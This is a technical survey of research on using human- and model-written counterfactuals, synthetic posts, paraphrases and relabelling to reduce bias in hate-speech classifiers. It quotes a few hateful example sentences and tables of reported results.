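Two of the researchers labelled 100 rewrites from each generator for each task, without seeing the originals. ChatGPT failed to change the label in 14% of the sexism cases and 42% of the hate-speech cases. Across all three generators, the failure rates were 57% for sexism and 70% for hate speech, so Polyjuice and Flan-T5 together failed about four times in five.

The table shows how much each source changed. Similarity compares the meaning of the two texts, and 1 means identical.

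| Source of flips | Words changed, sexism | Words changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The paper concludes that the models changed either too much or too little. This fits the hate speech data, but in the sexism data people changed slightly fewer words than Flan-T5 did and chose better ones. Flan-T5 turned "Women are more gentle than men" into "Women are less gentle than men", which is another generalisation about women and no less sexist.

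About half of the hate-speech rewrites required turning a harmless text into a hateful one, and ChatGPT often refused. The team removed replies containing "As a language model", but refusals worded differently stayed in the training data, labeled "hate".

They found these by measuring how much each text told a classifier about its label. The measure, pointwise V-information, is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y)$$

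where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives label $y$ after reading text $x$, and $p(y)$ is the probability it gives without any text. When both labels are equally common, a confident correct prediction scores 1, and a negative score means that the classifier leaned towards the other label. Four of the five lowest-scoring hate-speech rewrites were refusals. The lowest of all scored −4.4, so the classifier gave the label "hate" a probability of only about 2%. It was right, since the text was a recommendation to "promote respect and kindness".

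When ChatGPT did comply, its rewrites were formulaic. It turned "My neighbour is from africa" into "My neighbor is a filthy African", and the five hate-speech rewrites that were easiest to learn all contained the word "filthy". A classifier can label such pairs correctly by learning one adjective. The flips written by humans were harder to learn, which may be why the classifier learned more from them.

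These failure rates come from a 2023 model. Newer models may well flip labels more reliably, but refusals to write abuse come from safety training and won't necessarily disappear as models become more capable. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024) also found that language models were worse at flipping hate speech than sentiment, and that sentences flipped by people made much better training data. One obvious fix is to let the model try again, which *iFlip* (2026) does by giving it feedback on its earlier attempts. However, its experiments cover only film reviews, news topics and logical inference, which don't require the model to write hateful text.

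### Better scores, more false positives

Training on flips can increase bias even when their labels are correct. In 2022, Sen and colleagues experimented with only flips written by people, from the same sexism and hate-speech sources. They tested the classifiers on HateCheck and on tweets from other datasets that contained gendered words or other identity terms. The table shows the results for BERT before and after adding flips to the training data. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

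| Test data | Macro-F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Hate speech, tweets | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |

F1 rose in every row because the classifiers caught much more abuse, but in three of the four rows they also flagged more harmless text. Whether the improvement justifies the extra false flags depends on how common abuse is. Slightly more than half of the tweets in the sexism test were sexist. If only 100 of every 1,000 tweets with gendered words were sexist, the flips would help the classifier catch 31 more sexist tweets but also make it wrongly flag 189 more harmless ones.

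A website could raise its threshold to avoid some of those false positives. The flips did make the classifiers better at telling sexist tweets from harmless ones, since the detection rate rose by more than the false positive rate. But someone who looked only at F1 would see the improvement and miss the rise in false positives.

This happened because the quickest way for the human editors to make a sexist sentence harmless was often to remove the mention of women. ChatGPT did this too, rewriting "Women have more intuition than men" as "People have different levels of intuition regardless of gender". The new label is correct, but "women" now appears only in the sexist half of the pair, so the word becomes a stronger cue for sexism. In the sexism training set, flips also replaced half the ordinary harmless texts, some of which presumably mentioned women in passing.

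The problem also occurs on texts from the same source as the training data. Among those with gendered words, the false positive rate rose from 0.21 to 0.41, and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

HateCheck is the exception for hate speech, for the same reason. About 55% of the hate-speech flips changed an emotion word, such as "hate". These flips changed the attitude but kept the identity term, as flipping is meant to do, and the classifier improved on sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims". HateCheck has many short, clear statements of that sort. Tweets are messier, and the false positive rate for hate speech still rose on them.

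### Keeping the group in the sentence

Sen and colleagues sorted the rewritten sentences into two types and trained separate classifiers on each. In the first type, the rewrite changed the gendered word or identity term. In the second, it made a more general change, such as adding "not". Classifiers trained on the first type produced the most false positives on HateCheck for both tasks. For hate speech, training on an equal mixture of the two types reduced false positives without lowering F1, and the paper recommends mixing them.

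Mixing the two types of edit seems to help only modestly in the sexism results on familiar data. The false positive rate was 0.29 with edits to gendered words, 0.27 with the other edits and 0.25 with the mixture. All three rates are well below the 0.41 in the main experiment, which used randomly selected flips. Edit type cannot explain that difference, because even the worst of the three did better. These three classifiers were trained on a smaller share of flips (20% instead of 25%), so the composition of the training set may matter more than the type of edit.

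A generator can also follow a stricter rule than the human editors did, which is not to change the group that the sentence mentions. The following untested prompt applies this rule to sexism.

> Below are a text labelled **sexist** and the definition of that label. Rewrite the text so that the definition no longer applies. Keep the topic and every word that refers to **women or men**. Change the claim or attitude expressed about them. Do not replace one stereotype with another, even a flattering one. Do not add an apology or a lesson about respect. Stay close to the original in length, tone and spelling. If you cannot make the text harmless without removing the group or a slur, write "no valid flip".

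The easiest way to make "Women are too emotional to run a company" non-sexist is to replace "Women" with "Some people", but the sentence then no longer mentions women. "Women are too compassionate to run a company" does mention them but is still sexist, because the sexism data's definition includes positive stereotypes. "Women are too rarely asked to run a company" meets every condition. It is also a complaint about sexism, the type of harmless sentence that classifiers tend to flag.

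### CoBA: editing the claims separately

CoBA, the method of Jin and colleagues, builds the rule about what to keep into the procedure. It works on "triples", which are short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. "Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (Their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). The method has five steps:

1. Several classifiers of different types train on the original data. For each text, a standard technique finds the words that most affected each classifier's prediction.
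2. The classifiers vote. Words that matter to most of them count as decisive, and words that matter to only a few count as spurious. Developers can add words they already distrust to the spurious list, such as gendered words.
3. A language model splits the text into triples. It rewrites those with decisive words to fit the opposite label and leaves those with spurious words as they are.
4. The program swaps gendered words for those of the other gender, shuffles the remaining triples and drops a few at random.
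5. The language model turns the triples back into ordinary text.

The vote is based on the idea that different classifiers make different mistakes. They do differ on long film reviews, where all of them ranked the same word among their five most important less than 10% of the time. But classifiers trained on the same comments are likely to share a bias against a word like "gay". The word would then probably be voted decisive, and the language model would edit it. The developers' own list is therefore essential for identity terms.

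Hate speech poses a second difficulty. The rule leaves a triple unchanged if it contains a spurious word, even if it also contains a decisive one. In (women, are, inferior), "women" is spurious and "inferior" is decisive, so the rule, taken literally, preserves the insult and gives it a harmless label. Film reviews seldom have this problem, because the gendered words and the verdict are usually in different statements.

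CoBA did well on film reviews. On the reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had people rewrite to change the label, BERT's accuracy was 52.3% with ordinary training and 87.2% with CoBA. On ordinary reviews, three of four classifiers did better when trained with CoBA than with the human rewrites, though two of those three improved by no more than 0.3 points.

Jin and colleagues measured CoBA's effect on gender bias by training BERT further on film reviews and CoBA's rewrites of them, then running two tests of whether a language model prefers stereotyped sentences to alternatives. A score of 50 means no preference. CoBA's rewrites brought the scores from 58.6 to 51.4 and from 59.7 to 52.0, closer to 50 than any other method they tried. These tests measure the underlying language model, so they do not show whether a hate-speech classifier built on it would make fewer errors on texts about women.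 The experiments did not cover race.

The team also did not check how accurately the language model took texts apart and put them back together. In one of their examples, a woman who talks to her boyfriend becomes a man who talks to his boyfriend, so the relationship also changes from opposite-sex to same-sex.

### GENES: searching for a hateful version

Because ChatGPT so often refused to write hateful text, another approach is to do without its cooperation. Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*, propose a method called GENES that turns harmless comments into hateful ones. Flan-T5 suggests a rewrite, and a program scores it. With the settings that worked best, the score is

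$$g(\tilde{x}) = \left(p(a \mid \tilde{x}) \cdot B^{0.75} \cdot L^{0.25}\right)^{10}$$

Here $p(a \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the rewrite $\tilde{x}$ is hateful. $B$ and $L$ are the rewrite's BERTScore and BLEU score against the original, which measure similarity in meaning and in wording, respectively. The program tends to accept rewrites that score higher than the current version, but it occasionally accepts a lower-scoring one so that the search does not get stuck. The next suggestion starts from the accepted version.

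GENES extends earlier searches of this kind by rejecting any rewrite whose BERTScore falls below a fixed minimum. As Flan-T5 writes, GENES also adjusts the model's internal state to raise the classifier's "hateful" probability.

The researchers tested GENES on 300 harmless Reddit comments. A classifier judged 50% of its rewrites abusive, compared with 11% for Flan-T5 prompted with five examples. An earlier search method reached 83%, but mostly by producing text unlike the original comment. For rewrites that were both abusive and still similar to the original, the rates were 42% for GENES, 22% for the earlier search and 12% for prompting.

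A rewritten sentence can be abusive without being hateful, though. GENES added "and be d*mb" to "You could just stay in your state", which is rude but attacks no social group. Adding such sentences to the training data as hate speech mislabels them. The team added 800 rewritten sentences to 1,000 hateful and 4,000 harmless real comments, retrained RoBERTa and tested it on Reddit comments and two Twitter datasets. The false positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall, so they may be off by a percentage point or two.

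| Training data | F1, Reddit | F1, AbuseEval | F1, LatentHate | False positives, AbuseEval | False positives, LatentHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real comments only | 0.829 | 0.696 | 0.681 | 12% | 39% |
| With GENES | 0.830 | 0.750 | 0.578 | 23% | 70% |
| With prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.739 | 0.633 | 33% | 53% |

AbuseEval counts general insults as abuse, so training on insults helped. LatentHate requires an attack on a social group, and the classifier flagged most of its harmless tweets. False positives increased on both datasets whichever generator wrote the sentences. Part of the increase may come just from the number of hateful sentences added, which raised the hateful share of the training data from 20% to 31%. The experiment did not include a comparison with 800 extra real hateful comments, which would have shown whether this was the case.

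F1 on LatentHate recovered to 0.654 when a classifier trained on that dataset guided the search. This is still below the 0.681 from real comments alone, and the guided search required labelled data from a dataset that was supposed to be unfamiliar.

Van Supranes and colleagues did not measure error rates by group. Extra hateful sentences suit a classifier that misses attacks on a group, rather than one that already flags too many sentences that mention the group. To supply the extra hateful sentences, GENES would first have to write attacks on groups.

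### When machine rewrites beat human ones

*Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* (2024), a conference paper by Muhammad Atif Qureshi, Arjumand Younus and Simon Caton, reports that hate-speech classifiers can perform better when trained on flips written by language models than on flips written by people. This appears to contradict the findings of Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, who used two of the same generators.

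In *AI and Content Moderation for Online Hate Speech*, Younus took a different approach, generating flips only from hateful to harmless. Younus let ChatGPT rewrite freely instead of asking for the smallest possible edit, and combined its output with Polyjuice's. Younus also argues that human flips often leave some of the offence in place because the editors were trying to change so little.

The direction of the flips probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies. In the earlier study, half of the hate-speech flips required ChatGPT to write abuse, and it produced refusals that were labelled "hate" and many sentences that called neighbours filthy. The sexism flips went only from sexist to harmless. ChatGPT failed on 14% of these, compared with 42% of the hate-speech flips, and a mixture of sources worked better than human flips alone. The two studies' results are therefore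 fairly similar on the task most like the one Younus and colleagues set.

Polyjuice is harder to reconcile with Younus's ranking. Its sexism and hate-speech rewrites mostly kept their original label, so a mixture with many of them should contain a lot of hateful text labeled harmless. *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023), a study of content moderators, also gave up on Polyjuice because many of its rewrites of hateful tweets distorted the meaning or made no sense. ChatGPT's contribution may have outweighed these errors, or the test data may have favored a classifier that flagged less text. Younus's account doesn't include the error rates needed to tell which explanation is right.

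The same study of moderators reported that ChatGPT "over-corrected" hateful tweets and strayed far from their context. Younus and colleagues count that freedom as an advantage. But when the original and the rewrite share only a few words, the pair no longer isolates the words that determine the label, so in training the rewrite works more like an ordinary harmless sentence added to the data. Adding such a sentence can still reduce false positives, as the Wikipedia sentences of Dixon and colleagues did, but only if it names the group. In the hate-speech data of Sen and colleagues, ChatGPT removed identity terms more often than the human editors did. Before training on free rewrites, a developer should count how many still contain the term that the classifier over-flags.

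## Generating new sentences about under-represented groups

A language model can also write a new post from only a label and a group, such as "harmless" and "Muslims". Rewriting depends on the sentences a dataset already has, and many datasets have few about some groups, such as disabled people. With new posts, developers can choose how many of each kind to add. However, no person has labeled these posts, so their only label is the one in the prompt. They also have no matching original that differs from them in only one way.

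The harmless posts are the ones meant to reduce bias. They put a group's name in texts that are not hateful, as did the Wikipedia sentences that Dixon and colleagues added. Researchers often generate equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts about each group so that the group no longer predicts the label. As with label flips, if most of the other training data is harmless, the group's name is still a strong cue that a post is hateful, so equal numbers are safer when generated posts make up nearly all of the training data.

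### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write the 274,186 statements in *ToxiGen*, which cover 13 groups with roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless statements for each. Each prompt listed example sentences about one group, either all toxic or all harmless, and GPT-3 continued the list. The team took harmless examples from blogs and news articles and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit, then added the best of GPT-3's own sentences to the examples. They chose toxic examples without slurs or swearwords, and 98.2% of the finished statements contain none, so a classifier cannot sort them by looking for such words.

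For 14,174 statements, an existing toxicity classifier influenced GPT-3's choice of words. This method, called ALICE, scores each possible next word $w_{i+1}$ by

$$\lambda_L \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1} \mid w_{0:i}) + \lambda_C \log p_{\text{CLF}}(w_{0:i+1})$$

where the first term is how likely GPT-3 finds the word and both weights are 0.5. When the examples in the prompt are harmless, $p_{\text{CLF}}$ is the classifier's probability that the text so far is toxic. The method therefore searches for harmless sentences that the classifier would wrongly flag, which are the ones a biased classifier most needs to see. With toxic examples it does the reverse.

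The labels in the harmless half of the dataset are much more reliable than those in the toxic half. In a check of 125 prompts, human raters agreed with the intended label for 92% of the harmless sentences generated with ALICE but only 40% of the toxic ones. For sentences generated without ALICE, they agreed for 95% of the harmless ones and 68% of the toxic ones.

Training on the statements improved two existing classifiers on three sets of human-written posts. For HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive text, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66. Hartvigsen and colleagues did not report false positive rates by group, so it is unclear whether the harmless statements reduced bias. They also did not compare their statements with an equal amount of cheaper training data.

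### Generated posts against random edits

Casula and Tonelli (2025) made that second comparison in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*. They drew 1,000 posts at random from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, added about 30,000 synthetic ones, and repeated the experiment with five different draws. They used three open generators, each in a plain version and a version trained to follow instructions: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), OPT (1.3 billion) and T5 (770 million).

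The researchers either fine-tuned the generator on the 1,000 labelled posts or gave it a few-shot prompt containing three posts with the desired label. In half of the setups, the prompt also named one of seven categories, as in "Write a hateful social media post about gender". For harmless posts, they left out "hateful". Combining six models, two methods and two kinds of prompt gave 24 setups.

In each setup, the generator produced 100,000 posts, half for each label. A DeBERTa classifier trained on the 1,000 real posts then discarded any generated post whose label differed from its prediction. This filtering risks preserving that classifier's biases. The researchers kept up to 15,000 posts per label and trained a new DeBERTa classifier on the real and synthetic posts together.

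One simple alternative was to repeat the 1,000 posts until there were 31,000. Another was EDA ("easy data augmentation"), which randomly edits real posts by replacing words with synonyms, inserting words, swapping two words or deleting some. For example, a deletion might turn "The new mosque on our street looks beautiful" into "The new mosque our street looks beautiful". The table gives F1 for the hateful class on other posts from the corpus. The last column uses the best of the 24 setups separately for each row, so it overstates how well the generators perform.

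| Test posts about | No additions | Repetition | EDA | Best generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0.652 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.709 |
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.682 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.578 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.801 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.589 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.791 |
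| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.620 |

The best generators probably matched EDA, but they cost far more. EDA scored higher than every generator overall and in every category except age, but most of its leads over the best generator were smaller than the variation between draws. On macro-F1, one Llama setup was slightly ahead of EDA (0.801 against 0.799).

EDA's lead was much larger on HateCheck, the set of short test sentences. For sentences about women, F1 was 0.142 with no additions, 0.297 with the best generator and 0.400 with EDA. For sentences about Black people, the figures were 0.216, 0.457 and 0.643.

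These scores are poor. At an F1 of 0.400, the classifier still missed roughly three quarters of the hateful sentences about women. Most of HateCheck is hateful, and a classifier that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 0.87 on the templates that exist for all seven groups. The rise in F1 therefore mostly reflects the classifier flagging more sentences, and could hide an increase in false positives. EDA also widened the gap between the best and worst groups from 0.15 to 0.24, with women scoring lowest.

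### Why the random edits did so well

Casula and Tonelli suggest that small edits make a classifier more robust, while generators add noise. The first half of that explanation is only partly convincing, because repeating the posts without any edits produced a little over half of EDA's average gain across the seven categories. (Repetition barely changed the overall score, which is hard to square with a gain in every category, so one of those figures may be wrong.)

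Longer training probably explains much of this. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024), an earlier version of the study that did not use Llama, gives the training settings. The classifier with no additions went through 1,000 posts five times in batches of 16, or about 310 updates. Classifiers with the full 30,000 additions went through 31,000 posts three times, or about 5,800 updates.

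The rest of EDA's gain could come from its edits or its balanced labels. Half of EDA's copies were hateful, compared with about a quarter of the corpus, and the repeated posts apparently kept the original proportion. A run that repeated the posts with balanced labels would have separated the two explanations.

Ratings of the generated text suggest that noise did not limit the generators. Two annotators judged 70 posts from each setup. Among posts that made enough sense to judge, 74% to 98% had the correct label, but only 36% to 72% had the correct category. For example, one generator produced an insult about white men when asked for a post about age. Naming the category made the posts more realistic in 10 of 12 comparisons.

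How realistic the generated posts were had almost no connection with how well the classifier did on the corpus. In four setups, none of the sampled posts were realistic, yet the resulting classifiers had an average F1 of 0.681, compared with 0.688 for the other 20. Few-shot T5 without a named category produced only nonsense, but the classifier trained with its output still reached 0.700.

Nonsensical texts may have helped because of the filter. To pass it, a text had to look hateful or harmless to a classifier trained on the real posts, so it presumably contained words the classifier already associated with that label. Training on these texts would reinforce those associations, which helps to classify more posts from the same source.

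On HateCheck, realism did seem to matter. For sentences about women, the four nonsense setups averaged 0.15, about the same as no additions, and the other 20 averaged 0.22. Naming the category raised the score for women in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the overall score on the corpus in only six. A developer who tested only on familiar data could easily conclude that neither realistic text nor naming groups was useful.

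EDA also preserves any link between a group and a label, because each copy keeps the group and label of its original. If most of the real posts containing "gay" are hateful, most of the copies will be too. New harmless posts could weaken that link, but the experiment reported F1 and not false positive rates, so it does not show whether they did. EDA's higher F1 is therefore a weak reason to choose it for a classifier that over-flags posts about a group.

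In an earlier version of their work, Casula and Tonelli combined the two methods by training classifiers on 15,000 EDA copies and 15,000 generated posts. The best mixture reached an F1 of 0.722, but only six of the 16 mixtures beat EDA alone.

### When real data is plentiful

The ranking could change with more real posts. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2024) compared language models with older methods on six datasets. The language models were worth their cost only when there were very few original examples, and the older methods often did as well or better. A thousand real posts may already be too many for a language model to have a clear advantage.

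Random edits may also lose their value on larger datasets. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) combined EDA-style edits with spelling errors and automatic paraphrases on datasets of roughly 11,000 to 55,000 texts. Macro-F1 fell in 15 of 20 comparisons across five transformer models (the family that includes BERT) and four datasets. The experiment does not isolate the effect of EDA, but it suggests that a dataset of 50,000 posts should not be expected to gain as much as one of 1,000.

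### What paraphrasing does to group mentions

Paraphrasing a large dataset avoids inventing posts, but it can remove the groups the new data is supposed to represent. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) had three language models paraphrase about 30,000 posts from the same corpus, and each paraphrase kept the label of its original.

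A RoBERTa classifier trained only on paraphrases scored lower on the corpus than one trained on the real posts (macro-F1 of 0.754 to 0.772, depending on the language model, against 0.811), but much higher on HateCheck (0.603 to 0.665 against 0.386). A classifier trained on both paraphrases and real posts still scored about 0.81 on the corpus, and scored 0.558 to 0.619 on HateCheck.

Two annotators then read 3,000 of the paraphrases. Almost half no longer matched their original label, mostly because a hateful post had become harmless. Half of the sample came from hateful posts, so the share of mismatches in the full data would be lower. More than a third had lost the reference to the group, with gender, race and sexuality affected most. When a post mentioned several kinds of identity, its paraphrase kept one or none over half the time.

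The paraphrases also replaced slurs with polite words. The words most typical of hate about gender were insults in the real posts, but "woman" and "women" in the paraphrases. For hate about sexuality, the top word in the paraphrases was "homosexual". A classifier trained on this data could learn to treat such words as signs of hate, which is the bias developers want to remove.

That may explain part of the improvement on HateCheck, where a classifier that treats group names as hateful will catch more hate speech. Filtering out paraphrases whose labels seemed wrong cut the hateful share of the training data from 26% to between 2% and 4%, and the HateCheck score fell back to between 0.346 and 0.371. Casula and colleagues did not report false positive rates, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

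### More groups and more generators

In the largest recent test, *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), eight language models wrote short monologues about 34 groups in the voices of 2,285 described characters, who expressed either positive or negative views. Six automatic judges, rather than the prompt, determined each text's label, and at least four had to call a text hateful for it to count as such. Only 13.9% of the 791,283 texts met that standard. In a check of 400 texts, the majority view of three people matched the judges' label 87% of the time.

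The final training set has 67,452 texts, with up to 1,000 hateful texts and as many harmless ones for each group. Zhang and colleagues used it to further train four existing hate-speech classifiers. Their F1 scores rose by 0.04 to 0.11 on a test set written by language models. On three human-written sets, the average change ranged from a loss of 0.008 to a gain of 0.020, and one classifier's score fell from 0.908 to 0.846 on a set of tweets. Much of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from the classifiers adapting to machine-written text.

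They also compared training on one group with training on all 34. The table shows F1 on the machine-written test set for Qwen 2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Group | No training | About 2,000 texts on that group | About 67,000 texts on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.233 | 0.552 | 0.796 |
| Men | 0.385 | 0.411 | 0.845 |
| Black people | 0.393 | 0.634 | 0.796 |
| Asian people | 0.292 | 0.625 | 0.671 |
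| White people | 0.304 | 0.457 | 0.817 |

The full set was better for every group, but it was more than 30 times larger. A fairer comparison used DeBERTa and kept the total at 10,000 texts. Increasing the number of groups from five to 34 raised average F1 by 0.023, and increasing the number of generators from one to eight raised it by 0.040. A team that needs better coverage of one group should therefore probably try other generators before generating thousands more posts with the same one.

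Most of the eight generators were small open models, and the commercial ones were inexpensive versions. Zhang and colleagues did not include EDA, so it is still unknown whether a stronger generator would beat random edits. Because they did not report false positive rates by group, it is also unknown whether harmless posts written by a stronger generator would stop a classifier from over-flagging the groups they mention.

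## Dialect: bias against African American English

Identity swaps and newly generated posts both act on words that name a group, but a classifier can also be biased against Black writers whose posts contain no such words. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores that the toxicity classifier Perspective gave to pairs of equivalent sentences. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless.

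African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. It is common among Black Americans, but many do not use it and some other people do. A classifier can detect the dialect from a verb form ("he be working"), a missing "is", a spelling such as "finna" (going to) or a swearword used for emphasis. Swapping "Black" for "white" changes none of these. It also copies the original label, which may be wrong for text in this dialect.

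### The gap in the labels and in the classifiers

Sap and colleagues studied two widely used sets of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used an automatic detector to estimate, from each tweet's vocabulary, how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller set (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.36). Removing all tweets that contained a particular word barely changed these correlations, whichever word it was, so deleting a few words from the data would not remove the link.

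They then trained a classifier on each set. The table shows how often it wrongly gave a tweet the label in the second column.

| Training data | Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The accuracy figures do not reveal the problem. On the smaller set, the classifier was more accurate for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). That set consists of tweets found by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, and annotators labelled more than three quarters of the tweets offensive. A classifier that labels nearly every tweet in the dialect offensive will usually agree with such annotations. The error rates in the table are also calculated as if the annotators were always correct, so they don't count harmless tweets that both the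 annotators and the classifier labelled offensive.

The gap was smaller for tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the smaller set gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the comparison assumes that both groups write offensive tweets equally often. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the bias in all five Twitter datasets they tested.

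### Telling annotators about the dialect

To test whether annotators were misreading the dialect, Sap and colleagues had online workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| Information shown | Could offend someone | Offends me |
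|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone. Only the author's likely race significantly affected whether the workers themselves were offended.

The instructions for the two informed groups also explained that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and some workers may have followed that hint. Even so, the experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, which they may not be able to infer from the tweet alone.

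Asking speakers of the dialect to label the data is more direct. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, a study of emotion classifiers, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) used only Black speakers' labels for tweets with many features of the dialect. Other annotators' labels were more strongly associated with features such as swearwords than the speakers' labels were. Measured against the speakers' labels, the popular classifier SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 60% of those tweets, compared with 25% of tweets in general American English. The study had only three such speakers, too few to represent a community, but a developer could use the same approach to correct a hate-speech dataset.

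### Relabelling tweets after translation

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, had a language model help with the correction. They used 86,000 tweets from the larger dataset, with the labels reduced to toxic and harmless. The procedure had five steps:

1. The dialect detector picked out tweets that were probably in African American English. Annotators had called 8,260 of these toxic.
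2. GPT-3 translated the tweets into white-aligned English, guided by four example translations from a linguist's work.
3. Two classifiers judged each translation, one trained on the original tweets and the other on translated ones.
4. If either classifier found the translation of a toxic tweet harmless, the program changed the original tweet's label to harmless.
5. A new RoBERTa classifier trained on the original tweets with the corrected labels. The translations served only to choose the labels.

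For example, GPT-3 translated "Retweet if you fuck with this" as "Retweet if you like this", and the label changed to harmless. The procedure changed 954 labels, or 12% of the 8,260. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

The team compared this with general debiasing methods that do not change the labels. Learned-Mixin trains RoBERTa together with a simple model whose only input is the dialect estimate, to make RoBERTa less likely to learn the same cue. The other methods train on a third of the tweets. AFLite discards tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, and DataMaps-Hard keeps those for which RoBERTa has the least confidence in the given label.

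The first two columns of results use the dataset's own test tweets. The other columns show how often each classifier flagged tweets in a separate sample of 12,000, written by authors who had stated their race.

| Method | F1 | False positives, African American English | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
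| Learned-Mixin | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the tweets | 92.2 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 1.59 |
| DataMaps-Hard | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Relabelling | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Relabelling gave the fewest false positives on African American English and the smallest gap between Black and white authors. Its slightly lower F1 may not mean the classifier is less accurate, because the test labels contain the same bias, so some correct decisions count as errors.

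The evidence on authors is weaker than it looks in the table. About 9% of the people surveyed were Black, so the sample probably contains around 1,100 of their tweets. The fall from 12.6% to 10.6% would then be a difference of about 20 tweets.

The experiment also didn't compare the procedure with changing 954 toxic labels to harmless at random, which would have shown how much the translations contributed. The procedure only changes labels in that direction, so the classifier would probably flag fewer tweets in the dialect whichever toxic labels were changed.

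### When a translation changes the meaning

Relabelling assumes that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label because they mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues point out that this would not hold for swapping one group's name for another, which changes the meaning. It also fails if the translator softens an abusive tweet into a harmless one, because the program then labels the original tweet harmless too. This is a serious risk, since many of the paraphrases that Casula and colleagues examined had turned hateful posts into harmless ones.

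The method also depends on the classifiers that label the translations. If they give too much weight to the word "gay", a harmless tweet containing it will keep its toxic label after translation.

Zhou and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and strongly caution against using it in practice. GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of African American English, and the model could add toxic language to some translations. They recommend human-written translations and annotators who speak the dialect or have studied it.

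### Balancing the corpus

A developer can also choose the training tweets so that dialect no longer predicts the label. Iftimie and Zinn tested this in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2020, posted online in 2025). They used the same 100,000 tweets with the original four labels, and removed white-aligned tweets until both dialects were equally common. Each dialect kept roughly its original mix of labels in one training set, while both had the same mix in another.

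The classifier's results differed between the dialects in three ways: how often it called tweets abusive, how often it recognised abusive tweets and how often it recognised normal ones. These gaps added up to 0.305 with the original mix of labels and 0.307 with the equal mix, so equalising the labels alone did not help.

For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 tweets in the dialect are toxic, but annotators label 400 of them toxic. After balancing, 40% of the white-aligned tweets are labelled toxic too, so the dialect as a whole no longer predicts the label. But the 100 mislabelled tweets remain in the training data, and the classifier still learns from them that phrases like "his ass" are toxic.

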